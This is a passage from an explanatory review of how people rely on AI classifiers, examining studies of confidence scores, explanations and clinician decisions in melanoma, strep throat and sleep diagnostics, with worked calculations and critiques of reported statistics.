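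Confidence rarely decided which answer a team chose. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the reason for each revised answer. When agreement between the two systems had not settled the answer, teams relied on their own knowledge in 75% of cases, on an explanation in 10% and on confidence in under 4%. Choices based on confidence were right 54.5% of the time, but the percentages imply only about 11 such choices, six of them correct, which is too few to show whether relying on confidence was better than guessing.

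Explanations that cited specific clues from the question increased "appropriate switching" by 12%, the paper's main result for explanations. The paper also describes this as people abandoning wrong answers 12% more often. So the figure measures how often teams dropped a wrong first answer, not their overall accuracy or how well they resisted wrong advice. The paper gives no denominator or significance test, and doesn't specify whether 12% means percentage points or a relative increase.

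There was little room for such an increase across all the questions. When a team's first answer was wrong and an AI system had supplied the right one, the team already switched about 96% of the time, often because it had no confident answer of its own. The 12% may therefore apply to a smaller set of harder choices.

The tournament was also observational. Systems that cited clues may have been better at answering questions, so switching to their answers would have been appropriate even if nobody read the citations. Evidence from the question predicted whether an answer was right, and players tended to choose explanations that contained it. But their choices were also related to quotation marks and wording that resembled the question, which were weak signs of a correct answer.

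In one round, a system with 95% confidence agreed with the players' answer, while another gave a different answer with 80% confidence and cited the question's text. The players trusted the citation, switched to the second system's answer and were right. The explanation outweighed the higher score and improved the decision, which can happen when the scores are poor. Comparing scores from two systems is especially risky, because an answer with 95% confidence from one may be less likely to be correct than an answer with 80% confidence from the other.

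### Explaining the uncertainty itself

The explanations described so far give reasons for the classifier's answer, but a designer could instead explain why the classifier is unsure. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lung-cancer model that wrongly predicted cancer in a 71-year-old man. The model's uncertainty was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the feature "smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw this said doctors needed to know how much the man smoked, not just whether he did. Explaining the uncertainty this way suggests a useful next step, finding out how much the patient smokes, which a low confidence score or an ordinary feature attribution might not suggest.

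Their method compresses the input into a small set of numbers, which the classifier uses to make its prediction. A second network tries to rebuild the original input from the same numbers. It does this badly for inputs unlike the training data, on which the classifier is also more likely to be wrong. With x_j for feature j, x̂_j for its rebuilt value and ω_j for its share of the influence on the prediction, the uncertainty is

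$$\sigma(x) = \sum_j \omega_j\,|x_j - \hat{x}_j|.$$

Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution. Suppose the second network rebuilds a blood cell's nucleus with an error of 0.4 and the background with an error of 0.5, and the nucleus has 80% of the influence on the prediction and the background 20%. The nucleus then contributes 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and the background 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the uncertainty map highlights the nucleus even though the network rebuilt the background less accurately.

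Wang and colleagues tested these maps with five medical experts, who each judged predictions for nine images of blood cells. The experts first saw the prediction and its uncertainty score and said how much they agreed. They then saw the map and said whether it had changed their confidence in the prediction.

With scores alone, the experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 58% even if the responses were independent, and they weren't, because each expert gave six of them. Half of the wrong predictions also had low uncertainty scores, so an expert who used the scores as intended would have had reason to accept those predictions.

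The maps tended to raise experts' confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. For wrong predictions with low uncertainty, the results were mixed. In four responses experts became more confident, explaining that the map matched their own sources of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues treat this as a partial defence of the maps, but these experts became more confident in a wrong answer.

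This pilot had no comparison group that looked at the images again without a map, and it measured reported changes in confidence rather than final diagnoses. None of the nine images combined a correct prediction with high uncertainty, so the pilot could not show whether the map helped experts recognise wrong predictions or just made them doubt every uncertain one.

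## Clinicians using diagnostic classifiers

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or online workers, who had little training in the task and little at stake. The doctor with the photographed mole has years of training and is responsible for the decision. Training might make explanations more useful, because the doctor can check them, or less useful, because the doctor already has a firm opinion. In studies, explanations have not clearly helped clinicians tell right advice from wrong. Some clinicians also follow advice far less often than lay people do, even when it would help them.

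### Melanoma diagnoses with named features

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, asked 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists, to diagnose photographs of melanomas and harmless moles. They had trained a classifier to detect features that dermatologists look for, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge. It diagnosed melanoma when it found at least two melanoma features. Clinicians could therefore see a feature named and outlined on the photograph, whereas an ordinary heat map shows only where to look. The researchers chose outlines because their dermatologist advisers complained that heat maps hid the mole.

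Clinicians judged the same 15 photographs in three rounds, at least two weeks apart. They first worked alone, then saw the classifier's diagnosis, and finally saw its diagnosis with an explanation and a verbal indication of its confidence. The trust and confidence figures in the table are averages of the published results for high- and low-confidence diagnoses.

| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
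|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (average for melanomas and moles) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the classifier | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the classifier was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Trust in the classifier's diagnosis (1 to 10) | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10) | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |

Seeing the classifier's diagnosis raised clinicians' accuracy by six percentage points. Adding explanations raised it by only another 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = .34). The classifier alone was 81% accurate, so clinicians would have done better by accepting every diagnosis.

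Explanations made clinicians agree with the classifier slightly more often, but did not make them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Assuming the classifier was right on 81% of the photographs they saw, their agreement with its right answers rose by about 2 percentage points, from 80% to 82%. Their agreement with its wrong answers rose by 5 percentage points, but this increase was not statistically significant.

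Chanda and colleagues report that explanations increased trust by 17.5%, but the average rating rose by only about 0.2 points out of 10, or 3.5%. The larger figure seems to be an average of the percentage changes for individual photographs, which exaggerates increases. If a clinician's trust rises from 4 to 8 for one mole and falls from 8 to 4 for another, the changes of +100% and −50% average +25%, even though average trust has not changed. The reported 12% rise in clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses has the same problem.

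Even the small rise in trust may not be due to the explanations. They always came in the last round, after clinicians had seen the photographs twice and used the classifier. A group that repeated the second round without explanations would have shown how much trust rises with familiarity alone.

Clinicians' trust did not depend on the classifier's confidence, averaging 6.95 for high-confidence diagnoses and 6.96 for low-confidence ones in the last round. The display may be partly responsible, because it described each feature as having "strong evidence" or "some evidence" instead of giving a percentage. The researchers counted a diagnosis as high-confidence if at least one feature had strong evidence, even though the classifier needed two melanoma features to diagnose melanoma. Clinicians may reasonably have thought that strong evidence for one feature was a poor guide to whether the diagnosis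 was right. Unless the high-confidence diagnoses were more accurate, which the trust ratings don't establish, the equal ratings don't show that clinicians failed to use the confidence information.

Clinicians rated their trust at 7.55 when their diagnosis matched the classifier's and 4.8 when it didn't, a gap more than ten times the size of the rise between the second and third rounds. This doesn't prove that agreement causes trust, because clinicians gave their diagnosis after seeing the classifier's, and someone who distrusted the classifier's diagnosis would both reject it and rate it low. Most of the clinicians had also given a diagnosis in the first round, before they saw any advice, so a better test would be whether they trusted the classifier more when it matched that diagnosis.

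When clinicians and the classifier both diagnosed melanoma, the clinicians trusted it somewhat more if both had also picked the same features (correlation 0.23). But clinicians often chose different features from each other. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), two clinicians looking at the same mole scored 0.28 on average, and a clinician and the classifier scored 0.27. Because clinicians agreed so little on features, a match with one clinician's reasons is weak evidence that the classifier is right.

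### A systematically biased model

In a 2023 study in the medical journal JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from a systematically biased model, meaning one that repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake. They found that image explanations did not protect the clinicians from this bias.

By contrast, most students noticed the wolf-and-husky classifier's reliance on snow once they saw explanations. But the researchers had asked those students how the classifier worked, whereas a clinician is focused on diagnosing the patient and can easily overlook or explain away an odd highlighted region. Chanda and colleagues designed their named features to avoid the confirmation bias that ordinary heat maps encourage.

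### Dermatologists who kept their own diagnosis

The dermatologists' main problem in the 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues was ignoring good advice. The 223 participants, who had 15 years of experience on average, rated 24 skin lesions on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant". They then saw a scripted AI's rating on the same scale, without an explanation, and could change their own. They knew that the AI was 80% accurate, and it was right on 19 of the 24 lesions.

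The AI's advice raised the dermatologists' accuracy by only one percentage point, from 63.9% to 64.9%. They kept a wrong first answer despite correct advice in 1,245 of 1,384 cases (90%), and gave up a correct first answer after wrong advice in 82 of 569 cases (14%). By count, underreliance was about 15 times as common as overreliance. Accepting all the advice would have brought their accuracy to 79%.

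Participants switched to wrong advice in 14% of the cases where they could have, and to right advice in only 10%, so the high share of right answers they kept doesn't mean that they recognised wrong advice. Küper and colleagues conclude that participants could distinguish right from wrong advice to some extent, because they moved their ratings slightly further towards right advice, but any such ability was slight by either measure.

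The scoring rule complicates the comparison because it made errors harder to correct than to introduce. It counted ratings between 41 and 60 as wrong for every lesion. A dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 after correct advice that a lesion was malignant still counted as wrong, while one who moved from 35 to 45 after wrong advice counted as giving up a right answer. But the rule doesn't fully explain the reluctance, since participants moved on average only about a tenth of the distance towards the AI's rating.

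The AI's ratings also didn't help the dermatologists choose when to switch. Each rating was a random 15 to 25 points from the end of the scale, so the AI always seemed fairly sure, whether or not it was right. Useful confidence scores might have made the dermatologists less reluctant to switch, but this experiment can't show that.

Dermatologists who trusted the AI more corrected more of their errors, but also gave up more of their right answers. Trust thus made them more willing to switch without making them more selective. It also explained little of their behaviour. Küper and colleagues report that it accounted for 24% of the variation in how often people corrected errors, but their test statistic implies about 6%. (The 24% appears to be the correlation, 0.24, before squaring.)

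### Sleep specialists and transparent advice

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) studied eight professionals on a task close to their ordinary work. They searched recordings of sleeping patients for arousals, brief disturbances that help doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. A trained neural network suggested where arousals began. In some sessions it also showed its confidence, the threshold it used and the signals that had most influenced it. Participants got this help either from the start or after they had marked the arousals in a recording on their own.

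On a ten-point scale, the specialists rated their trust in the AI at 7.3 without the extra information and 8.8 with it. They rated their confidence in their own unaided scoring at 8.4. Explanations and confidence scores always appeared together, so their effects on trust can't be separated. Participants found them about equally helpful, rating the confidence display at 8.5 and the explanations of individual arousals at 8.4. The averages are uncertain because there were only eight participants. They may also be too favourable, because a significant number of experts declined to take part, mainly out of concern that AI would replace them or that they would be giving away expert knowledge.

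Performance is harder to judge. Kraft and colleagues report that the extra information improved specialists' performance by about 30% when they used the AI to review their own scoring. Their F1 score, which combines the share of marked events that are real with the share of real events that were marked, was 0.59 with the extra information and 0.52 without it, a rise of 13%. The 30% comes from dividing each result by the AI's own score on the same recording. The AI scored lower on the recording used with the extra information (0.66) than on the one used without it (0.75), so the specialists came closer to matching it. When specialists had the AI's help from the start, they scored 0.54 with the extra information and 0.58 without it.

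The F1 scores also measure agreement with the kind of labels the researchers used to train the AI. Specialists matched those labels better with AI help than alone, but their agreement with a consensus of human scorers did not improve. Where experts disagree this much, following the AI may bring a clinician closer to one laboratory's habits without making the diagnosis more correct.

One specialist trusted the AI more than its accuracy justified, describing it as "95% correctly marked" when only 62% of its markings matched the reference labels. The AI found 81% of the labelled arousals. With AI help, the specialist marked 311 events, while the reference contained 160. The specialist had also marked too many events when working alone, so the AI was not the only cause of the overmarking.

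In the last session, the same specialist looked only at the AI's suggestions and accepted nearly all of them. The resulting count of arousals was closer to the reference than anyone else's under the same conditions, because the AI happened to do well on that recording. But the specialist had stopped checking the parts of the recording where the AI had marked nothing, a risk that the count alone would not reveal.

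### Familiar scores, new displays

Clinicians also compare a classifier with the tools they already use. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024), 121 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed throat infections from smartphone photographs and lists of symptoms. For the first four patients, they had the Centor score, a widely used checklist for strep throat. For the next four, they had advice from a mock-up AI, which was always right. Each participant saw this advice with one of three randomly assigned additions: the AI's performance figures, bars showing the influence of features such as redness and pus, or similar cases.

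| | Trust (1 to 7) | Agreement with the tool | Tests ordered for patients without strep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 4.95 | 42% | 30% |
| AI with performance figures | 4.65 | 69% | 45% |
| AI with feature bars | 4.62 | 63% | 51% |
| AI with similar cases | 4.82 | 76% | 40% |

Trust was significantly lower for the AI with performance figures or feature bars than for the Centor score. Nobody saw the AI's advice on its own, so this comparison cannot show whether either addition lowered trust in the AI. Clinicians may have preferred the Centor score because it is a checklist they knew and medical organisations endorse it. Trust did not differ significantly among the three AI displays.

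Participants agreed with the AI more than with the Centor score, even though they trusted it less. Gomez and colleagues interpret this as a mismatch between what clinicians report and what they do, which other researchers have also found. But the comparison is unfair to the Centor score. The AI labelled each patient "positive" or "negative", while the Centor score gave a probability of 11% to 17% for the patients who had strep. A clinician who read "15%" and answered "negative" was following the score sensibly, but the analysis counted this as disagreement. The patients shown with the AI also differed from those shown with the Centor score.

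The comparisons among the AI displays are fairer because clinicians were randomly assigned to them. Clinicians agreed with the AI significantly more often when they saw similar cases than when they saw feature bars. Because the AI made no mistakes, more agreement meant more accuracy. The result can't show whether similar cases would help clinicians catch an AI error or make them accept it.

Gomez and colleagues also describe a 2020 study of skin-cancer diagnosis by Tschandl and colleagues. Clinicians were more accurate than they were alone when they saw the classifier's probability for every diagnosis, but not when they saw only the probability of malignancy or similar images with known diagnoses. One possible reason is that the probability of malignancy doesn't help a doctor choose between several harmless conditions. As for the similar images, Chanda and colleagues note that participants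 mostly ignored the explanations.

Kraft and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues, in which physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice. Physicians were more accurate with local explanations, which pointed to features of the patient's own image, than with global ones, which relied on typical examples. Local explanations also made physicians more receptive to the advice, so some of the gain in accuracy could have come from following a mostly correct AI more often. A trust questionnaire would probably miss this influence, since physicians were largely unaware of it.

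The evidence on confidence displays remains mixed. In a small study by Jungmann and colleagues, cited by Gomez and colleagues, radiologists' trust in a breast-lesion classifier depended mainly on how certain its predictions were. That fits the breast-cancer experiment, in which low scores reduced trust, but not the melanoma study, in which ratings stayed flat. The melanoma display showed confidence for separate features instead of for the diagnosis, which may explain the difference.

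### What changes with expertise

In the study by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists with more years of practice trusted the AI less. They corrected fewer errors after correct advice but kept more correct answers after wrong advice. Years of practice had no significant correlation with accuracy, either before or after advice, so the experienced dermatologists had no better grounds than their junior colleagues for preferring their own opinion, at least on these photographs.

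Dermatologists' confidence in a particular diagnosis was a better guide to whether it was right than their seniority. They were more often right when they were sure, and they changed those answers less. Ignoring advice only when sure can work well, but in this experiment people mostly ignored it when they were unsure too.

Findings conflict on which clinicians benefit from explanations. In the melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying device) tended to gain more from explanations, though the correlation was only 0.2. Clinicians who rarely used dermoscopy were the most accurate group when they saw only the classifier's diagnosis, and their accuracy fell most when they also saw explanations. By contrast, in a 2023 X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues, less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, and experts did not benefit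 significantly.

The vocabulary of the explanations may account for some of this. The melanoma classifier gave reasons such as "pseudopods or radial lines at the lesion margin", which help only a reader who can recognise them. Marking a suspicious spot on an X-ray may help a general physician find something that a radiologist would have seen anyway. Nobody has tested this by giving both kinds of explanation to the same clinicians, but it fits a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, also summarised by Kraft and colleagues. The review found that clear and clinically relevant explanations often increased clinicians' trust, while ambiguous or technical ones could reduce it.

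Less experienced clinicians seem to gain more from the advice itself. A meta-analysis by Krakowski and colleagues, cited by Küper and colleagues, found that clinicians at every level benefited from AI help, and those with limited experience benefited most. But in Küper and colleagues' own study, junior dermatologists, with five years of practice or less, gained no more than the others. Wrong advice can mislead even experienced clinicians, as it did in the study by Tschandl and colleagues.

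Appropriate reliance depends mostly on how a clinician's accuracy compares with the classifier's on the case at hand, and years of training are a rough proxy for this. In both dermatology experiments, the classifier was about 15 percentage points more accurate than the participants working alone. These specialists were in much the same position as online workers whose AI was more accurate than they were, and who would have done better by following more of its advice. Unlike the lay people who judged skin lesions in the experiment by Ventura and colleagues, dermatologists can assess the diagnoses well themselves, but this also gives them an opinion to defend.

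### What vignettes leave out

These studies tested expertise more than responsibility. The sleep specialists scored long recordings, but the other participants judged short cases, each with a photograph and sometimes a few symptoms. No patient's treatment depended on the answers. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues took part anonymously and without pay. Real responsibility might make doctors check advice more carefully, or it might make them follow advice because they fear having to explain why they overruled a correct warning. None of these studies varied responsibility, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

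Doctors judging a photograph also have less information than usual. In the clinic, they can ask whether the mole has changed, compare it with the patient's other moles and check the family history. This information could justify overruling a classifier that uses only the photograph. Specialists were 64% to 66% accurate on photographs alone, but they would probably do better with the patient in the room, so these figures probably overstate how much they should defer to the classifier.

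The mix of cases matters even more. Half the lesions in the melanoma study were melanomas, but most moles that people show a doctor are harmless. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 81% of melanomas and 81% of harmless moles. If half the lesions are melanomas, 81% of its "melanoma" labels are right. If only 2 in 100 are melanomas, it will give that label to an average of 1.6 melanomas and 18.6 harmless moles, so only 8% of its "melanoma" labels are right. A doctor who trusted the labels as much in such a clinic as in the experiment would remove many harmless moles. The study's photographs were also unusually difficult, because they all showed lesions that someone had decided to biopsy.

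Doctors choose treatments as well as diagnoses, and a study's scoring can overlook the treatment. Chanda and colleagues let clinicians answer "nevus (excise)", meaning a mole that was probably harmless but that they would still remove. If the lesion was a melanoma, the analysis counted this answer as wrong, even though the doctor would have removed the cancer and a laboratory would have identified it. In the study by Tschandl and colleagues, AI support led dermatologists to switch from invasive treatment to monitoring for some harmless lesions, and measuring only diagnostic accuracy could miss this benefit.

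Clinicians can also postpone a decision. In the strep-throat study, they ordered tests for about half of the uninfected patients when the AI's advice came with feature bars, compared with 30% when they used the Centor score. A person who accepts an AI's diagnosis may still want it confirmed, but researchers who allowed only two answers would count this as full reliance. Kraft and colleagues cite work by Amarasinghe and colleagues showing that including realistic options, such as passing a case to a senior expert, can change the conclusion about whether explanations are useful.

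Short studies also tend to relax time constraints. The sleep specialists took about twice as long when the AI showed its confidence and explanations. When the AI helped from the start, the median was 36 minutes instead of 18. They became faster with practice. The study required them to engage with the explanations, whereas a busy doctor may look only at the diagnosis.

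## Why appropriate trust does not always improve decisions

Suppose the mole classifier's scores are well calibrated, and the doctor trusts it a lot when it shows "melanoma, 92%" and very little when it shows "melanoma, 55%". The doctor's trust is then appropriate, but it may not improve decisions. Rejecting the 55% answer helps only if the doctor has a better than 55% chance of diagnosing that mole correctly, and the score doesn't measure the doctor's accuracy.

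### Comparing two chances of being right

The ideal rule is to follow the classifier when its chance of being right on the case is higher than the user's own. To see why, take a group of cases that look alike to the user, with the same confidence score and the same degree of doubt. The classifier is right on a share c of them, the user on a share h, and both on a share b. The choice matters only where they disagree. Following the classifier there gains the share c − b, and keeping the user's answer gains h − b. The classifier is the better choice when

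$$c - b > h - b, \quad\text{which means}\quad c > h.$$

This treats all mistakes as equally bad, which isn't true in melanoma diagnosis, but it shows that the user needs to know both c and h. A perfectly calibrated confidence score supplies only c, so the user still has to estimate h.

Suppose that a classifier is right on 55% of its low-confidence cases, and a user who distrusts it there answers those cases alone.

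| Right answers per 100 low-confidence cases | User is right 50% of the time | User is right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Following the classifier | 55 | 55 |
| Answering alone | 50 | 65 |
| Effect of distrust | −5 | +10 |

Both users trust the classifier less where it is less reliable, so a researcher who compared their switch rates with the confidence scores would find the same sensible pattern for each. But one user gets five fewer answers right because of this distrust, and the other gets ten more.

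### When people and classifiers find the same cases hard

Designers usually hope for complementary performance, in which the user and the classifier together are more accurate than either alone. This is possible only if the user is right on some of the cases the classifier gets wrong. If a classifier answers 75% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a user answers 65% correctly, the possible improvement depends on how many mistakes they share.

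| Overlap of mistakes | At least one is right | They disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The user also misses everything the classifier misses | 75% | 10% |
| Their mistakes are unrelated | 91% | 42.5% |
| They never miss the same question | 100% | 60% |

If the overlap is complete, even a user who always knew which answer to choose would do no better than the classifier.

The 75% and 65% come from the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Confidence scores led people to rely more on the predictions that were more likely to be right, but did not make their final answers more accurate. Participants working alone were less accurate than the classifier in every confidence band, though the gap was smaller at low confidence. The researchers had expected people to improve on the classifier in those low-confidence cases, but the profiles that were hard for the classifier were also hard for the participants.

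Zhang and colleagues suggest that this overlap explains why appropriate trust did not improve decisions. When the classifier's confidence was high, people already agreed with it on most cases, so trusting it more changed few answers. When its confidence was low, their own answers were no better than the classifier's. Half the participants knew the person's marital status, information the classifier lacked, but this probably gave them little advantage.

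The experiment may also have been too small to detect a gain. Suppose that a score of 90% raises the switch rate by 20 points, that people working alone get 75% of those cases right, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. They would disagree with the classifier on 30% of the cases, so showing the score would change 6 answers in 100, correcting 4.5 and making 1.5 wrong. If this happened in two of the five confidence bands, overall accuracy would rise by 1.2 points. With 36 people in each group and 40 trials per person, the standard error of the difference between groups is at least 1.6 points, which is larger than that gain.

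A direct test would use two sets of questions. People's average accuracy would be the same on both sets, and so would the classifier's, but people and the classifier would struggle with the same questions in the first set and with different questions in the second. If overlapping mistakes limit the benefit of confidence scores, showing the scores should raise accuracy more in the second set. Zhang and colleagues call for such a test. In a card game by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, players corrected fewer wrong guesses when the AI shared their mistakes. This came close to a direct test, but all the players saw the AI's estimates.

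A 2023 experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, described in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), offers some suggestive evidence. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People judged 55% of the reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Choosing at random between their own answer and the AI's would have given an accuracy between 73% and 81%, so they must have been choosing well from case to case.

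Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Another possible explanation is that people could easily see the AI's mistakes on birds but shared more of its mistakes on reviews. The average accuracies aren't enough to tell these two explanations apart.

### Users' confidence in themselves

A user who doesn't know their own accuracy on a case has to go by how confident they feel. Suppose a doctor feels 80% sure about a kind of mole but is right on only 60% of them, and the classifier's calibrated score is 70%. The doctor will keep their own answer and get ten fewer right in every hundred than if they had followed the classifier, even if their trust in the classifier matches its accuracy exactly.

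*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with the census income task. Participants made predictions and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. The researchers compared this confidence with the participants' accuracy, using the formula for expected calibration error. In the first experiment, 94 people also saw a trained classifier's prediction before giving a final answer. Those whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly tended to show more underreliance (correlation 0.40) and more overreliance (0.34).

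These correlations don't show that misplaced self-confidence causes bad reliance. Ma and colleagues used the older kind of reliance measure, which includes mistakes that people had already made on their own, so someone who is worse at the task will tend to score badly on both reliance and the fit between confidence and accuracy. If two people always report 80% confidence, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, the less accurate person has the worse fit and also starts with twice as many mistakes. The measure of fit is also noisy, because it uses only 20 answers per person. With four answers in each of five bins, someone whose confidence fitted perfectly would still have an average error of about 0.16. This noise may make any real relationship look weaker than it is.

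Half the participants in this experiment saw the classifier's confidence score. They relied on the classifier less than the other half did, rejecting more of its correct predictions (underreliance) and accepting fewer of its wrong ones (overreliance). They were no more accurate, and their self-confidence was no better calibrated.

The next experiment left out the classifier and tested three ways of improving self-confidence on 241 people:

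- One group had to name features that favoured the opposite answer and the most likely reason they might be wrong.
- Another could bet up to 10 coins on each prediction, with 200 coins worth a dollar.
- A feedback group first made 20 extra predictions, learning after each whether it was right and whether they had been too confident or not confident enough. They then saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

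People who argued for the opposite answer, received feedback, or placed bets were all more accurate than a control group. Arguing and feedback also improved the fit between confidence and accuracy, but betting did not. The bets paid even odds, which gave people little reason to think about degrees of confidence.

Arguing for the opposite answer was the most mentally demanding condition. People in the control group rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the opposite-answer and feedback groups rated theirs, although the control group's confidence was the least appropriate. Users' own ratings are evidently a poor measure of whether their confidence is appropriate.

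In the final experiment, 117 people worked with the classifier and its confidence scores, about half of them after the feedback session. When they disagreed with the classifier, people who had received feedback more often chose the answer held with higher confidence, whether it was their own or the classifier's. They underrelied on the classifier less and were more accurate both before and after seeing its advice. Their overreliance did not change significantly. They also made more errors when the classifier's confidence was misleading, such as when it gave a wrong answer a high score. Following the more confident party will sometimes lead to such errors even when the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

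The feedback group had practised on 20 extra cases with the right answers, though, which could explain much of the improvement. Before they saw any advice, they were right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the classifier. Starting with fewer mistakes reduces underreliance as Ma and colleagues measured it, even if people use advice no better. The groups did not differ significantly on a stricter measure, accuracy on the cases where people and the classifier initially disagreed. The study had no comparison group that got the same practice and answers but no feedback about its confidence.

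Designers could also let software make the comparison. In another 2023 experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, Hemmer and colleagues trained a model both to classify images and to predict how people would classify them. The model classified an image if its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for a person, and people classified the rest. Together, people and the model classified 84% of images correctly, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the model alone. This method applies the ideal rule without relying on users' trust, but the model must be trained on examples of people's past answers.

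### What the meta-analyses found

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Its effect sizes are in Hedges' g, which can be read like the Cohen's d used for the speed-dating results.

People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, as the table shows.

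| Comparisons | Together, against the better of the two | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All (370) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI better than people (249) | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than AI (121) | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.65 |
| AI's confidence shown (101) | −0.12 | −0.31 to +0.07 |
| AI's confidence not shown (269) | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |
| Explanation shown (142) | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
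| Explanation not shown (228) | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |

Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered most. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so when the AI was better, overruling it mostly reduced accuracy. When people were better, they avoided the AI's mistakes and also made better decisions with it than they did alone.

Neither confidence scores nor explanations made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should put less effort into studying them. The averages with and without explanations are nearly the same, but the evidence on confidence scores doesn't justify that advice. The average was 0.17 higher with scores than without, and if the two estimates are independent, the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.1 to +0.45, which includes a useful benefit. The experiments with and without scores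 also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, which could hide a real effect or create an apparent one.

On image tasks, people and AI together did about as well as the better of the two alone (+0.07), but on tasks with purely numerical data they did much worse (−1.08). This may be because people can see things in a photograph that a classifier misses, and have little to add to a table of numbers. But people's accuracy may also be closest to the AI's on image tasks, and because the analysis looked at each factor separately, it cannot rule that out as the reason.

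A newer analysis by the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) found a similar pattern with generative AI such as chat models. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 effect sizes in 420 papers) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone. The analysis excluded simple predictive models and shallow classifiers, so it is only indirect evidence about a system that labels moles. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

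Unlike the 2024 analysis, this one found that AI assistance improved people's performance over working alone by more when the AI's output came with explanations (p = .002). Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. Even if explanations caused the larger improvement, they may just have led people to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were more often, as in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment.

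Explanations are only weakly correlated with trust ratings. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.19, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. They call this correlation both "moderate" and "weak", but by their own cut-offs it is weak. Results varied widely between studies. Most studies measured trust with questionnaires, so the analysis doesn't show whether people followed the right answers.

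Even when an explanation increases trust, decisions may not improve. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an assistant that answers users' questions about an AI's predictions. People who trusted the AI more corrected more of their own mistakes, but they also gave up more of their right answers, and the two effects cancelled out.

### When the classifier is much better than its user

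Suppose the supplier improves the mole classifier until it is right on 98% of moles, while the doctor alone is right on 80%. Assume that their mistakes are unrelated and that the doctor judges disagreements well, overruling 75% of the classifier's wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones. The table compares this classifier with one that is no more accurate than the doctor.

| Per 100 moles | Classifier right on 80% | Classifier right on 98% |
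|---|---|---|
| Only the doctor is right | 16 | 1.6 |
| Only the classifier is right | 16 | 19.6 |
| Mistakes the doctor corrects | 12 | 1.2 |
| Right answers the doctor spoils | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Final accuracy | 90.4% | 97.2% |

The same skill that raises the weaker classifier's accuracy by ten points lowers the better one's by almost a point. To improve on the better classifier, the doctor would have to overrule no more than about 6% of its correct answers on which they disagree. Confidence scores could help if most of the remaining mistakes had low scores, because the doctor could then check only the few moles with low scores.

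The remaining mistakes may also be harder to catch, although this is an argument rather than an experimental result. Developers can most easily find and fix mistakes that are obvious to people, so the mistakes that remain may be on moles that the doctor also finds difficult. The doctor would then be right on fewer than 1.6 of the cases that the classifier misses. The doctor also has little opportunity to learn what the mistakes look like, because with a classifier that is right 98% of the time, there is a two-in-three chance that 20 laboratory results will reveal none. But some classifiers still make mistakes that anyone would notice, especially on photographs unlike their training data.

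Average accuracy can also understate the value of checking an AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it may be worth keeping a person involved if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. Suppose the classifier misses 2 melanomas among 1,000 moles, and the doctor overrules it only when it labels a worrying mole harmless. If the doctor catches one of the two melanomas and removes 30 harmless moles, there are 29 more mistakes than before, so accuracy falls. But if missing a melanoma is as bad as 50 unnecessary removals, the checks prevent more harm than they cause.
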